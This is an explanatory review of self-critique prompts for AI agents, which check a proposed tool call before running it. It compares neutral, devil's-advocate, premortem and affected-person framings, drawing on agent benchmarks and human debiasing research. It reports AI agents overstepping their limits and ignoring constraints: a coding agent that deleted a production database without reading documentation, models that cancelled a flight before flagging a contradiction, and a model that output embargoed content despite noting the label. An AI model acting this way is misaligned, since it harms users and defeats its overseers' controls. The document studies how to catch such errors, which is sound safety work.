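# Devil's advocate, imagined failure and affected-person prompts for AI agents that check their own plans

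## What a self-critique step does and how its wording can vary

In a self-critique step, an AI agent examines an action it has proposed before carrying it out. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. The agent's developer writes the instruction for the step in ordinary language. The simplest instruction is a neutral one such as "check your work", which does not suggest whether the plan is sound.

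The developer can also use a framing, which places the model in a particular stance or imagined situation. With a devil's advocate framing, the model argues against the plan, whatever its own assessment. With an imagined-failure framing, or premortem, it assumes the action went wrong and explains why. With an affected-person framing, it judges the action from the position of someone who bears the consequences. All three come from methods that people use on their own plans. A developer needs to know whether these framings reveal more real risks than the neutral check does, and how many needless objections they produce.

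### Where the critique sits in the agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything it has observed so far, chooses the next step and makes a tool call. The software around the model runs the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing another step. The execution prompt in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) is typical. It instructs the model to make one tool call per turn, stop generating, wait for the result, and inspect the output and any errors before choosing the next action.

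This loop already corrects some mistakes without any critique. If the agent mistypes a command, it gets an error message and tries again. But some wrong actions return no error. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls these silent failures and gives the example of an agent that replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line. The edit lands on the wrong lines, and the tool reports success. In Althoubi's tests, edits that located their target by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a one-line shift.

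Other actions do return a result that shows the mistake, but too late. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nothing comparable exists for a file the agent has already deleted or an email it has already sent. In April 2026, a coding agent working on a task in a test environment deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from the cloud host Railway, that the interface ran the deletion immediately with no way to undo it, though Railway later recovered the data.

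The same thing happens in controlled tests. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on tasks in simulated environments, including some that an agent ought to decline or query. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel and rebook a flight under contradictory conditions. Seven models flagged the contradiction only after cancelling the flight, which was too late to help the traveller. For actions like this, the critique has to come after the agent proposes the tool call and before the software runs it.

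The self-critique step need not come before every tool call. Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that look something up, verify a condition or commit a change, and only 176 of the 541 tools in their environments commit changes. A developer worried about cost or delay could run the critique only before calls to that last group.

A separate critique pass may help. In the tasks where the warning sign surfaced only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures came after the sign had appeared in a tool result, so the agents had the information and went ahead anyway. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models the same scenarios in two forms, one where the model judged whether a proposed action should go ahead and one where it did the task itself with tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was doing the task, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to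 4.2%. A self-critique step returns the agent to judging, so it may recover some of that lost caution, but this is an inference because Pochampally did not test a critique step.

### The step as a procedure

1. The model receives the task, the proposed action with its exact arguments, and the known state, meaning whatever the agent has learned about its surroundings so far.
2. It receives an instruction that says how to examine the action.
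3. It writes a list of concerns.
4. The agent, or the software around it, decides: proceed, revise the action, ask the user, or stop.

Working systems fill in these slots differently. The critic prompt in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) takes the history and the proposal and returns a written critique and a verdict of approve or reject. It runs before every act. If an earlier attempt failed because of a syntax error and the agent has fixed the syntax, the prompt requires the critic to approve the repeat. Presumably the critic had been rejecting such repeats because they were repeats.

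In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic works inside a copy of the environment and checks the work so far against the live state of the application before judging it. It then returns a critique and a corrected next step, which the agent runs. An approve-or-reject verdict does not allow this "revise" option or a question to the user. Pochampally separates two reasons for asking the user a question. The agent may need permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") or it may lack a fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?").

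A critique prompt can produce an excellent list of concerns without changing what the agent does. Liu and colleagues describe agents that flag a constraint and then disregard it. In one run, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content anyway.

A critic does not have to be a language model. Althoubi uses an ordinary program as the critic, which checks in a few milliseconds whether a shell command parses, whether the tool exists and whether its options are valid. The program does not check whether the intended change is a good idea, so it passes a well-formed command to delete the wrong directory, which is the kind of mistake a self-critique step is supposed to catch.

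### A constructed example

The following case is invented, and it will serve throughout. A user asks an agent to free disk space on a server that several teams share. The agent proposes to delete all backups older than 90 days. Three things are wrong with this:

- One of the files is the last payroll backup that anyone can still restore.
- Another team runs a scheduled job that reads from the folder.
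- A retention rule, which obliges the organisation to keep certain records for a fixed period, covers part of the contents.

Each of these is a real risk, meaning a way the action would cause harm, as confirmed by something other than the critic. The confirmation can come from simulating the action, from expert review, or, as here, from a fault that the test's designer planted. Without it, the critic would be judging its own work, and any list of plausible worries would count as a success.

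For this action the instructions might read:

- Neutral check: "Review the proposed deletion and list any problems you find, or say that you found none."
- Devil's advocate: "Make the strongest case you can against this deletion, whatever you think of it."
- Imagined failure: "It is a month from now and this deletion has caused serious damage; explain what happened."
- Affected person: "You work on another team that depends on this server; judge the deletion from your position."

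### Four things the instruction can change

These sentences differ in the information they give as well as in stance. The affected-person sentence mentions that another team depends on the server, which the agent may not have known, and this points fairly directly to the scheduled job. If the wording had been "you run payroll", it would have pointed to the payroll backup instead. If the critic finds the risk that the sentence points to, the stance may have had little to do with it.

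The information in a prompt can therefore vary separately from its tone. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) shows how to do this with prompts for planning puzzles in which every action has preconditions. In the fuller version, the model takes each action, looks up its preconditions in a definition of the domain, verifies them and works out the resulting state. Other versions leave out the definition, and one also drops the numbered steps. All the versions have a neutral tone, so a difference in results between those with and without the definition would come from the facts supplied.

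Supplying facts is called grounding, and for some errors it is probably the only thing that would help. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder asked the agent to explain what it had done. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, quotes the agent's reply that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not read the documentation. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this account is right, telling the agent to argue against its plan would have helped only if doing so had led it to read the documentation.

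The instruction can also fix how many concerns the critic must raise. The backup deletion has three known risks, so if the instruction requires five concerns, even a perfect critic must add two that aren't real, unless it finds a real risk that the test's designer overlooked. If the instruction requires only one, the critic must leave out two real risks.

Self-critique prompts also differ in whether they allow "no fault found" as an answer. The planning prompts above allow it, since the model must finish with one of a few set verdicts and "the plan is correct" is among them. The neutral check for the backup deletion allows it too. The imagined-failure sentence does not, because it presupposes that the damage happened. The devil's advocate sentence also rules it out, at least if read literally. A model that obeys either of these two sentences must object to the plan even if it is sound.

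This makes the results of careless comparisons hard to interpret. Comparing "check your work" with "this deletion has failed, give five reasons" changes the stance, the number of concerns requested and the permission to find nothing at once. A cleaner test would keep the last two the same, for instance by adding "if no objection survives scrutiny, say so" to the devil's advocate instruction. That weakens the framing somewhat, and some would say it is no longer devil's advocacy.

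Small differences in phrasing also matter. Pochampally put the same 48 scenarios to ten models in five formats meant to be equivalent, such as a menu of options, the same menu in a different order and an open question. Changing the format shifted how often a model chose to act by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. By comparison, making the action irreversible lowered the rate of acting by between 16.7 and 63.3 points, depending on the model. For some models, then, rewording a question may affect the decision about as much as making the action irreversible. An experiment that tests only one sentence per framing cannot separate the effect of the framing from the effect of that sentence.

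### Counting what the critic gets right

Suppose the critic raises five concerns about the backup deletion. Two are valid, one about the payroll backup and one about the retention rule. It has no basis for the other three, which are that the server's clock is wrong, that the deletion will exhaust the memory, and that the disk is about to fail. It also misses the other team's job.

Recall is the share of real risks that the critique flags, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. Precision is the share of the critique's flags that are correct, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Requiring a longer list tends to raise recall and lower precision, so neither number is very informative alone.

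Researchers often count whole actions instead of single concerns. Take ten proposed deletions, of which four would do harm and six are sound. A sound one might be the same backup deletion after someone has copied the payroll file elsewhere, the other team has moved its job and the retention period has run out. The critic's results might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful deletions (4) | 3 | 1 |
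| Sound deletions (6) | 2 | 4 |

Recall is now the share of harmful actions flagged, 3 out of 4, and precision is 3 out of 5. The two flags against sound deletions are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 2 out of 6. The three baseless concerns listed earlier lowered precision but were not false alarms in this sense, because the deletion they objected to was harmful and the agent was right to hold back.

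Counting by action is easier, but it gives credit to a critic that objects for the wrong reason. *CriticTool* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had models examine a tool call they had just made, whereas the critics discussed here examine a call before it is made. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.6% on detecting whether the call contained an error and 55.7% on naming the type of error. Newer models may do better than this one from 2024, but the two scores measure different abilities, and an agent that has to revise its plan needs to be able to identify the type of error.

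A test also needs to include correct actions, because a critic that objects to everything catches every error but is useless, as Althoubi says of a verifier that refuses every action. Huang and colleagues included calls with no error for this reason, and found that weaker models labeled correct steps as mistakes. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark entirely from pairs of tasks, one without defects and a matching one with a single defect. A model scores only if it gets both right, and the best of the 17 models did so on 59.5% of pairs.

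Matched pairs reveal when a critic that otherwise looks competent is only reacting to keywords. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that mostly calls for asking permission when one of 14 risky words appears. The rule agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of 48 matched pairs. A critic that objects to the word "delete" would object equally to the harmful backup deletion and the sound one.

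Precision also depends on how many of the actions are harmful. Althoubi's command checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones, with a precision of 97.5%, but four out of five commands in that benchmark were invalid. If only 50 of 1,000 commands were invalid, the same checker would catch about 48 of them and raise 95 false alarms, and its precision would drop to about a third. Most of what a competent agent proposes is presumably fine, so a critic's precision could be much lower in use than in a test full of planted faults.

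## Arguing against the plan

The devil's advocate began as an official of the Catholic Church who argued against candidates for sainthood. Ozan Varol (2018) describes how organisations later adopted the practice by appointing someone to argue against the group's plans. With an AI agent, the developer gives this job to the model.

The idea is that a model may keep supporting a plan it has just produced, because everything already in its context influences what it writes next. If the agent has argued that old backups waste space and that 90 days is a safe cutoff, approval is a likely continuation. An instruction to argue against the plan makes approval unlikely. The model has to give the reasons against the plan that it left out, and those reasons are then in its context when it decides whether to act.

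This explanation is plausible, but researchers sometimes cite a narrower bias to support it. In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) justify their version of the step partly by position bias, which is models' tendency to favour the first or sometimes the second answer they see when comparing answers, whatever its quality. Choosing between answers is different from defending a plan, so position bias supports the explanation only indirectly.

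A critic told to object will object even to a sound plan, so the agent learns nothing from the critic's overall verdict. The individual objections can be useful, mainly when they name something the agent can look up.

### A prompt for the backup deletion

A full devil's advocate instruction for a plan to delete old backups from a shared server might read as follows. The prompt and the answer below it are invented.

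> An agent proposes to run the command below, which deletes every file in the shared backup folder that is more than 90 days old. You have the user's request, the command, the folder listing and the agent's notes. Make the strongest case you can against running the command, even if you would approve it yourself. For each objection, name the file, rule or process it concerns and say what harm would follow. Then say what in the listing or notes supports the objection, or what the agent would have to look up to settle it. Do not restate the reasons for the plan. If no objection meets these requirements, say so.

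Suppose the agent has listed the folder and looked at nothing else. A plausible answer would be:

1. The newest payroll backup of normal size is four months old. The later ones are only a few kilobytes each, so they may be failed runs. Deleting the older file could leave no payroll backup that works. The agent should try to restore a recent one first.
2. Several files contain financial records, which the organisation may have to keep for a fixed period. The agent has not looked up any retention rule.
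3. Deleting many large files at once may slow the server for other teams.

The objections about payroll and retention are correct, and the agent can settle them without deleting anything. The objection about slowing the server would apply to almost any large deletion, and nothing in the folder listing supports it. The critic also misses the other team's scheduled job. Nothing in the listing indicates that the job exists, so prompting for stronger objections probably wouldn't reveal it, unless one happened to be about who else reads the folder.

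Much of this prompt's effect comes from the request for supporting evidence, which a developer could add to a neutral check just as easily. The same goes for the permission to find nothing. Only the instruction to build the strongest case against the plan, regardless of the model's own assessment, makes this a devil's advocate prompt.

### Considering the opposite

The closest human equivalent of self-critique is having to consider that the opposite of a view one has already formed might be true. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments. One was about how people take in new evidence on social issues, where they tend to accept what fits their existing opinion. The other was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality, where they tend to look for confirmation.

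Lord and colleagues led participants to consider the opposite, either by explicitly telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected more of the bias than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

That comparison matters for agents because "be fair and unbiased" is a general instruction, somewhat like "check your work". People who receive it may already think they are being fair, and it doesn't tell them what to do differently. An instruction to consider the opposite gives them something specific to think about. The parallel is loose, because "be unbiased" is a warning about attitude, while a neutral check is an instruction to look for problems in a plan. Altered materials also produced the effect, so perhaps people don't need to adopt an opposing stance, as long as something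 brings the other possibility to their attention.

Experiments that ask people to question their own judgments often use milder wording than "argue against this". *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of attempts to reduce bias in judgment, describes one where participants evaluated a scientific study that either agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. Researchers asked them whether they would have thought as highly of the study if it had reached the opposite conclusion, and this weakened their bias toward findings they agreed with. In another experiment, people listed reasons why their answers to trivia questions might be wrong, and became less overconfident.

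The review also covers research in which people imagined an opponent. Participants estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed what someone who disagreed with them would say. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the average of the first guess and that of an imagined person who agreed. Participants improved their answers by simulating disagreement, without any new information. Of the human results, this is probably the most encouraging for self-critique, although estimating a weight is very different from deciding whether to delete something.

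The effect has limits. The same review describes a study in which participants saw data showing no link between certain personality traits and success as a firefighter, then had to explain why a link might exist. Those who explained two different possibilities read the data more accurately than those who explained one. In a follow-up, the benefit disappeared when participants did not find the alternative believable. By analogy, an agent may gain nothing from objections it has no reason to take seriously.

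The benefit can also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated suppliers after seeing an anchor, a figure that tends to pull later judgments towards it. Among those who saw a high anchor, considering the opposite lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 and the stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. Both effects were about 0.3 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, and service ratings did not change significantly.

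### Assigned and authentic dissent

Lord and colleagues had people question their own judgments, but in research on devil's advocacy proper, someone else usually does the questioning. Schwenk reviewed this research in a 1990 meta-analysis, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise as finding that individuals made better judgments when exposed to a devil's advocate than when not. Valacich and Schwenk, in a paper on groups that make decisions in person or over computers, report that past research found a similar advantage for devil's advocacy in groups when compared with an expert-based approach, in which no one sets out to create conflict.

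In a dissertation on intelligence analysis, Coulthart systematically reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong. But he found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against one's view, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. An agent that collects objections without weighing them would skip the more important step.

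The psychologist Charlan Nemeth makes the main case against devil's advocacy, arguing that pretending to disagree is a poor substitute for disagreeing. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she writes that people like the technique because they want the stimulating effect of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it. One study found that a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their initial view. A later one, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared an authentic dissenter with several kinds of devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate really held the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know the advocate's view. Judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with, authentic dissent did better.

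This result does not contradict Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and worse than a real dissenter. Varol makes a stronger claim, that for original thinking there is little meaningful difference between groups with a devil's advocate and groups with no dissenter. Even that may be compatible with Schwenk, because original thinking and sound judgment are different outcomes. Sound judgment is more relevant for an agent about to delete files.

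### Which explanations could apply to one model

Some explanations for these results apply only to groups. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly holds a different view stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a lone dissenter breaks the power of a unanimous majority, which frees others to speak even when the dissenter is wrong. A single model has no colleagues and faces no majority, so these reasons for preferring authentic dissent, and the social benefits of having any dissenter, have no obvious equivalent in self-critique.

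A person can consider the opposite alone, so the explanations for why it works carry over more easily to an agent checking its own plan. The debiasing review gives several. People may split the difference between their original view and its opposite, or they may become less certain and move to a middle position. They may also judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine it, so working through the opposite outcome makes it seem more likely.

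Averaging two estimates works well for a quantity such as the weight of a piano. An agent can't average deleting files and keeping them, though it could still choose a middle course such as moving them to cheaper storage. How easily a bad outcome can be imagined is a more doubtful guide to risk for a language model, which can write a fluent objection to practically anything. If the model treated that fluency as evidence, it would presumably overestimate the risk of every action it criticised.

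A simpler explanation, which fits a language model better, is that asking for reasons against a view brings up knowledge that the view had crowded out. A model that knows about retention rules may not mention them while planning how to free disk space, and a request for objections could prompt it to do so. This only works for knowledge that the model has or can get. A model criticising its own plan usually starts with the same information it had when planning, unlike a human devil's advocate, who may know things that the planner does not.

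The finding about people bolstering their first view might also apply to models. A model instructed to write objections could give each a perfunctory one-sentence rebuttal and proceed with more confidence than before. A developer can check for this by recording how often an objection leads the agent to look something up or change the action.

### A devil's advocate that prepares backups

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to agents that carry out tasks on websites. Their method dates from the period of GPT-4, and it differs from what its name might lead a reader to expect. It works like this:

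1. The model breaks the task into subtasks and proposes an action for the current one.
2. The software follows up with the words "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:". The model completes the sentence with an alternative action, and it can do this more than once.
3. The software puts the alternatives on a stack, a list from which it always takes the most recently added item. It adds the original action last, so that the original comes off first.
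4. The agent runs the original action.
5. The model compares the screen before and after, and answers yes or no to whether the action moved towards the goal of the subtask.
6. If the answer is no, the agent returns to the saved web address and tries an alternative.
7. If the stack runs out before the agent has finished the task, the model reviews its notes and writes a new plan.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to know the colour of a picture frame bought in November 2022. The account shows three orders from that month, any of which could contain the frame. The agent opens one and keeps the other two on the stack. If the first order doesn't include a picture frame, the agent goes back and opens the next without rethinking the whole plan.

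Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. They compared it with two other methods. Plan-and-act made a plan, followed it and revised it after failure. Tree search, which they wrote themselves from a published description, explored several possible next actions from the same point. All the agents used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with a limit of 30 actions, and the success rates for all three methods were measured after repeated attempts.

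| Method | Success rate | Plan revisions per task | Actions in first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | 23.5% | 0.64 | 6.39 |
| Tree search | 22.7% | 1.16 | 6.08 |
| Plan-and-act | 19.8% | 2.03 | 4.01 |

The lead over tree search is 0.8 percentage points, or six or seven tasks out of 812. Both success rates are close to 25%, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference could easily be chance. The lead over plan-and-act is about 30 tasks, which is more convincing. The clearest gain is that the agent made 45% fewer plan revisions than tree search, although it took slightly more actions in each attempt.

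The experiment does not isolate the effect of the prompt's wording. Wang and colleagues suspect that their tree search suffered because it sampled actions that were too similar. Telling the model to assume its answer is wrong would force it to offer something different, which is a reasonable argument for the prompt. But they did not compare the prompt with a neutral request such as "list two other actions you could take", which might have produced equally varied alternatives.

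More importantly for safety, nobody asks the model what could go wrong. It names another action without giving a reason to prefer it. Management researchers call opposition that includes a counterproposal "dialectical inquiry". Cosier describes the need to specify an alternative as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, and suggests the benefits may be available without one. By this definition, the prompt includes the counterproposal of dialectical inquiry but omits the criticism that defines a devil's advocate.

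In the backup example, the method could do serious damage. The model might propose compressing old log files as an alternative, and the software would put that on the stack. The agent would still run the deletion, because the original action always goes first. The model would then check for progress towards freeing disk space and find that the deletion had helped, so the agent would carry on without using the alternative. Even if the model noticed the loss of the payroll file, there would be no saved web address to return to. Preparing alternatives is useful only when trying an action does little harm and the agent can undo it.

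### A sceptical critic in insurance underwriting

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system that places the criticism better, always before the consequential act. An agent reads a firm's application for insurance and drafts a recommendation to accept it, decline it or refer it to somebody else. A critic challenges the draft, and the agent revises it once. A human underwriter then decides whether the insurer should take on the risk and on what terms. The agent cannot issue a policy itself.

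The critic checks the draft and the agent's chain of reasoning against the application and the insurer's guidelines. Its prompt casts it as a sceptical internal reviewer and tells it to challenge the recommendation. It must check every stated fact, look for unsupported assumptions and breaches of the guidelines, and make up at least one hypothetical scenario to test the decision. It must withhold approval unless it can verify every material claim. But the prompt lets it report no issues if it justifies this, so it is a milder opponent than a devil's advocate who must object whatever the facts.

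A critic that is given the agent's reasoning can see which step lacks support. But it also reads the whole argument for the recommendation, and the opposing role is meant to counter that argument's influence.

Roy and Singh ran the system on 500 cases with decisions validated by expert underwriters: 100 simple, 250 of medium difficulty and 150 complex. Both the agent and the critic used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the system with the same agent without a critic, and with manual decisions, which served as the correct answers.

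| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with invented or unsupported facts | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Share of key risk factors identified | 88% | 95% |
| Risky applications wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

With a critic, the agent decided about 20 more cases correctly. Most of the improvement came from complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. In simple cases, the agent was already right 98% of the time, and the critic added one percentage point. Roy and Singh also planted contradictory data in 30 further cases. The agent noticed the problem in 13 of them without a critic and in 27 with one.

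The critic caught 87% of the genuine issues. Roy and Singh report a "false positive rate" of 12%, meaning that human reviewers judged about one flag in eight to be a non-issue. That gives a precision of about 88%, but it doesn't measure how many sound recommendations drew an objection. The critic raised flags in 45% of cases, while the agent alone made a wrong decision in only 8%, so many of the flags must have concerned missing or unsupported details in recommendations that were otherwise correct.

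These are good results for a critique step, and expert decisions are a far better standard than the critic's own opinion. But they are weak evidence that opposition itself helps, because Roy and Singh did not test a neutral critic. Adding the critic gave the system a second pass over the documents, a chance to revise, and detailed instructions about what to check. An agent told to "compare every fact in this draft with the application and guidelines" would have had all of that without a sceptical role.

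Roy and Singh's examples suggest that the checking mattered a great deal. In one, the agent recommended insuring an apartment building from 1970 without requiring new wiring, and the critic cited the guideline on electrical systems in older buildings. In another, a restaurant stated in its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. Finding either problem required comparing documents carefully, and it isn't clear that a hostile attitude would help much with that. The critic and the agent also shared at least one blind spot, since neither fully recognised that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule.

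Roy and Singh caution that their curated cases are tidier than real submissions, and treat the results as an upper bound on what an insurer would see. The critique also raised the estimated cost of model calls from $0.29 to $0.55 per case. This increase is trivial compared with the cost of an underwriter's time, but it would add up for an agent that ran the critique before every tool call.

### How well models play the opponent

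How useful an assigned opponent is depends partly on how well the model can play the role. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examines this in the grading of school essays, a task quite different from approving an agent's actions. GPT-4o-mini played both an Advocate, who pointed out an essay's strengths, and a Skeptic, who replied with its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then rated the quality of each argument.

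The Skeptic followed its instructions less reliably than the Advocate (84.2% against 93.6%). Its most common mistake was commenting on the placeholders that replaced names and numbers in the essays, even though the instructions said to ignore them. An agent's critic could similarly object to an odd file name that has no bearing on the risk. The Advocate's weakness was that it exaggerated, for example by presenting flawed reasoning in an essay as strong.

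Keramati and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to each word, predicted the quality of its arguments. For the Advocate it did so only moderately, with best correlations with overall quality of 0.38 and 0.32 on the two sets of essays. For the Skeptic the best correlations were about 0.2. The model that rated the arguments may have had biases of its own, and GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model. But if the pattern holds for newer models, low confidence would be a poor guide to which objections a developer should discard.

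## Imagining that the action has already failed

In an imagined-failure prompt, the developer tells the agent to assume that its plan has failed and to explain why, whereas a devil's advocate prompt leaves open whether the plan will work. For example, the developer would write "This deletion went wrong. Why?" instead of "What could go wrong with this deletion?"

A model that is asked why its action went wrong only has to find a cause. It doesn't also have to decide whether the problem is likely enough to mention, as it would if asked what could go wrong.

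Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, because people look back on something that has not happened yet. Managers usually call it a premortem, by analogy with the postmortem that follows a real failure. Articles often claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying what will go wrong. If that also held for language models, it would be a strong argument for this framing.

### Where the 30% comes from

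The figure goes back to *Back to the future* (1989), in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington studied how people explain events. They varied whether an event was certain or merely possible, and whether it lay in the past or the future. Applied to the agent that wants to delete old backups from a shared server, the combinations would look like this:

| | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | "The deletion caused serious damage last month. Explain why." | "The deletion will cause serious damage next month. Explain why." |
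| Possible | "The deletion may have caused serious damage last month. Explain why it might have." | "The deletion may cause serious damage next month. Explain why it might." |

People's explanations depended more on whether an event was presented as certain than on whether it was set in the past or the future. They gave longer explanations, and relied more on specific episodes, when the researchers presented the event as certain. "Hindsight" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the effect. If language models respond the same way, telling a model that its action will certainly cause damage next month should work about as well as telling it that the action caused damage last month.

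Tense may still have some effect. In other experiments, people who thought about future events, such as ordering a pizza, pictured more typical versions of them than people who thought about past events. When participants drew past or future vacations, judges who did not know which was which found the future ones more typical. But people are usually surer about the past than about the future, so certainty could again explain part of the difference.

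Collins reports in *The premortem* that treating the event as certain raised the number of reasons people gave by about 30%, and that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess the quality of those reasons. Gary Klein, the psychologist behind the premortem, wrote in a 2007 article that their study showed a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but the study does not support the word "correctly". *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, by the Alliance for Decision Education, is even less accurate because it turns the increase into a probability, saying that people who imagine the event have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes".

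Suppose an agent's critic lists ten concerns about an action and four are real risks, for a precision of 40%. A 30% increase would bring the list to 13. If the three extra concerns are as good as the others, the critic has found about one more real risk. If all three are baseless, recall stays the same and precision drops to 31%. The 1989 result doesn't show which of these would happen.

### Klein's premortem

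Klein turned prospective hindsight into an exercise for teams. NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout that the US National Weather Service based on his 2003 book, describes it as follows:

1. The team members familiarise themselves with the plan.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed disastrously. The crystal ball does not show why.
3. Each person takes three minutes to write down every reason they can think of.
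4. Everyone shares one reason in turn, and a facilitator records them, until the lists run out.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and schedules a second meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to stay alert to problems that may be emerging.

According to Klein, people who worry about a plan still assume, without noticing, that it will work, and this limits what they think of. Imagining that the plan has already failed removes that assumption.

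Two of his cases, which Collins retells, suggest that this account is incomplete. In one, a military project was developing algorithms for air campaign planners. During the premortem, a previously silent team member pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve this but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other, a research team discovered that it would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned the review during the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

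In both cases somebody in the room already had the information. The laptop problem seems to have been partly social, since people held back what they knew until the exercise made it acceptable to speak. A single model has no colleagues to offend, so the missed review is closer to what might happen with an agent, where the model has relevant information but does not connect it to the plan.

MITRE's *Premortem*, a worksheet from a non-profit that does research for the US government, adds a step that would be easy to put in a prompt. The team first describes the failure in vivid detail, without discussing causes, and then lists what might have led to it. This gives people a particular outcome to explain, such as "payroll staff cannot restore their records", rather than just the general idea that the plan failed.

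### More reasons, lower confidence and better decisions

A premortem can produce a longer list of reasons the plan might fail, lower people's confidence in the plan or lead to a better decision. These are separate outcomes, so an experiment that shows one of them does not establish the others.

The evidence is mixed on whether a premortem produces more reasons for failure than other methods that also direct people towards failure. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario, and the number of reasons did not differ significantly. In another, with 82 people and an unfamiliar, complex plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The types of reasons differed between the methods in both experiments, so an agent might find different risks with each prompt even if it found the same number.

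The best-known test of Klein's method, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins's *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), measured confidence. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu pandemic under five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem condition.

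The most useful comparison is with the group that listed only cons. Those students also looked for faults, but without assuming failure, so the assumption seems to have added doubt beyond what looking for faults produced. That added doubt is an improvement only if the students had been too confident.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for responding to a possible security breach at their university. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than in the other two groups, a large effect (0.81 standard deviations). Imagining complete success made no significant difference compared with the unrelated task, which suggests that treating an outcome as certain does not lower confidence by itself.

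In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did one in groups. This is mildly encouraging for a model working alone, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a real difference.

A much larger set of studies points to a side effect. In *Problems with Premortems*, a poster with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, Gandhi (2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. The participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad outcome and gave reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no imagination exercise.

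The premortem reduced overconfidence, most clearly in comparison with imagining success. But it made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

A language model has no self-esteem to protect in any obvious sense, so it may not share this bias, but it could produce the same kind of explanation for other reasons. "The disk failed the following week" explains a lost backup but does not help an agent decide whether to delete anything. A developer can guard against this by requiring every explanation to trace the failure to something the agent did or could have checked.

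Two experiments come closer to measuring whether decisions improve. In *How to catch a black swan* (2016), which Collins describes in detail, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff had 101 experienced programme managers and engineers look for risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. They worked in teams of four to six and had 45 minutes. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed, which is much closer to asking "what could go wrong?".

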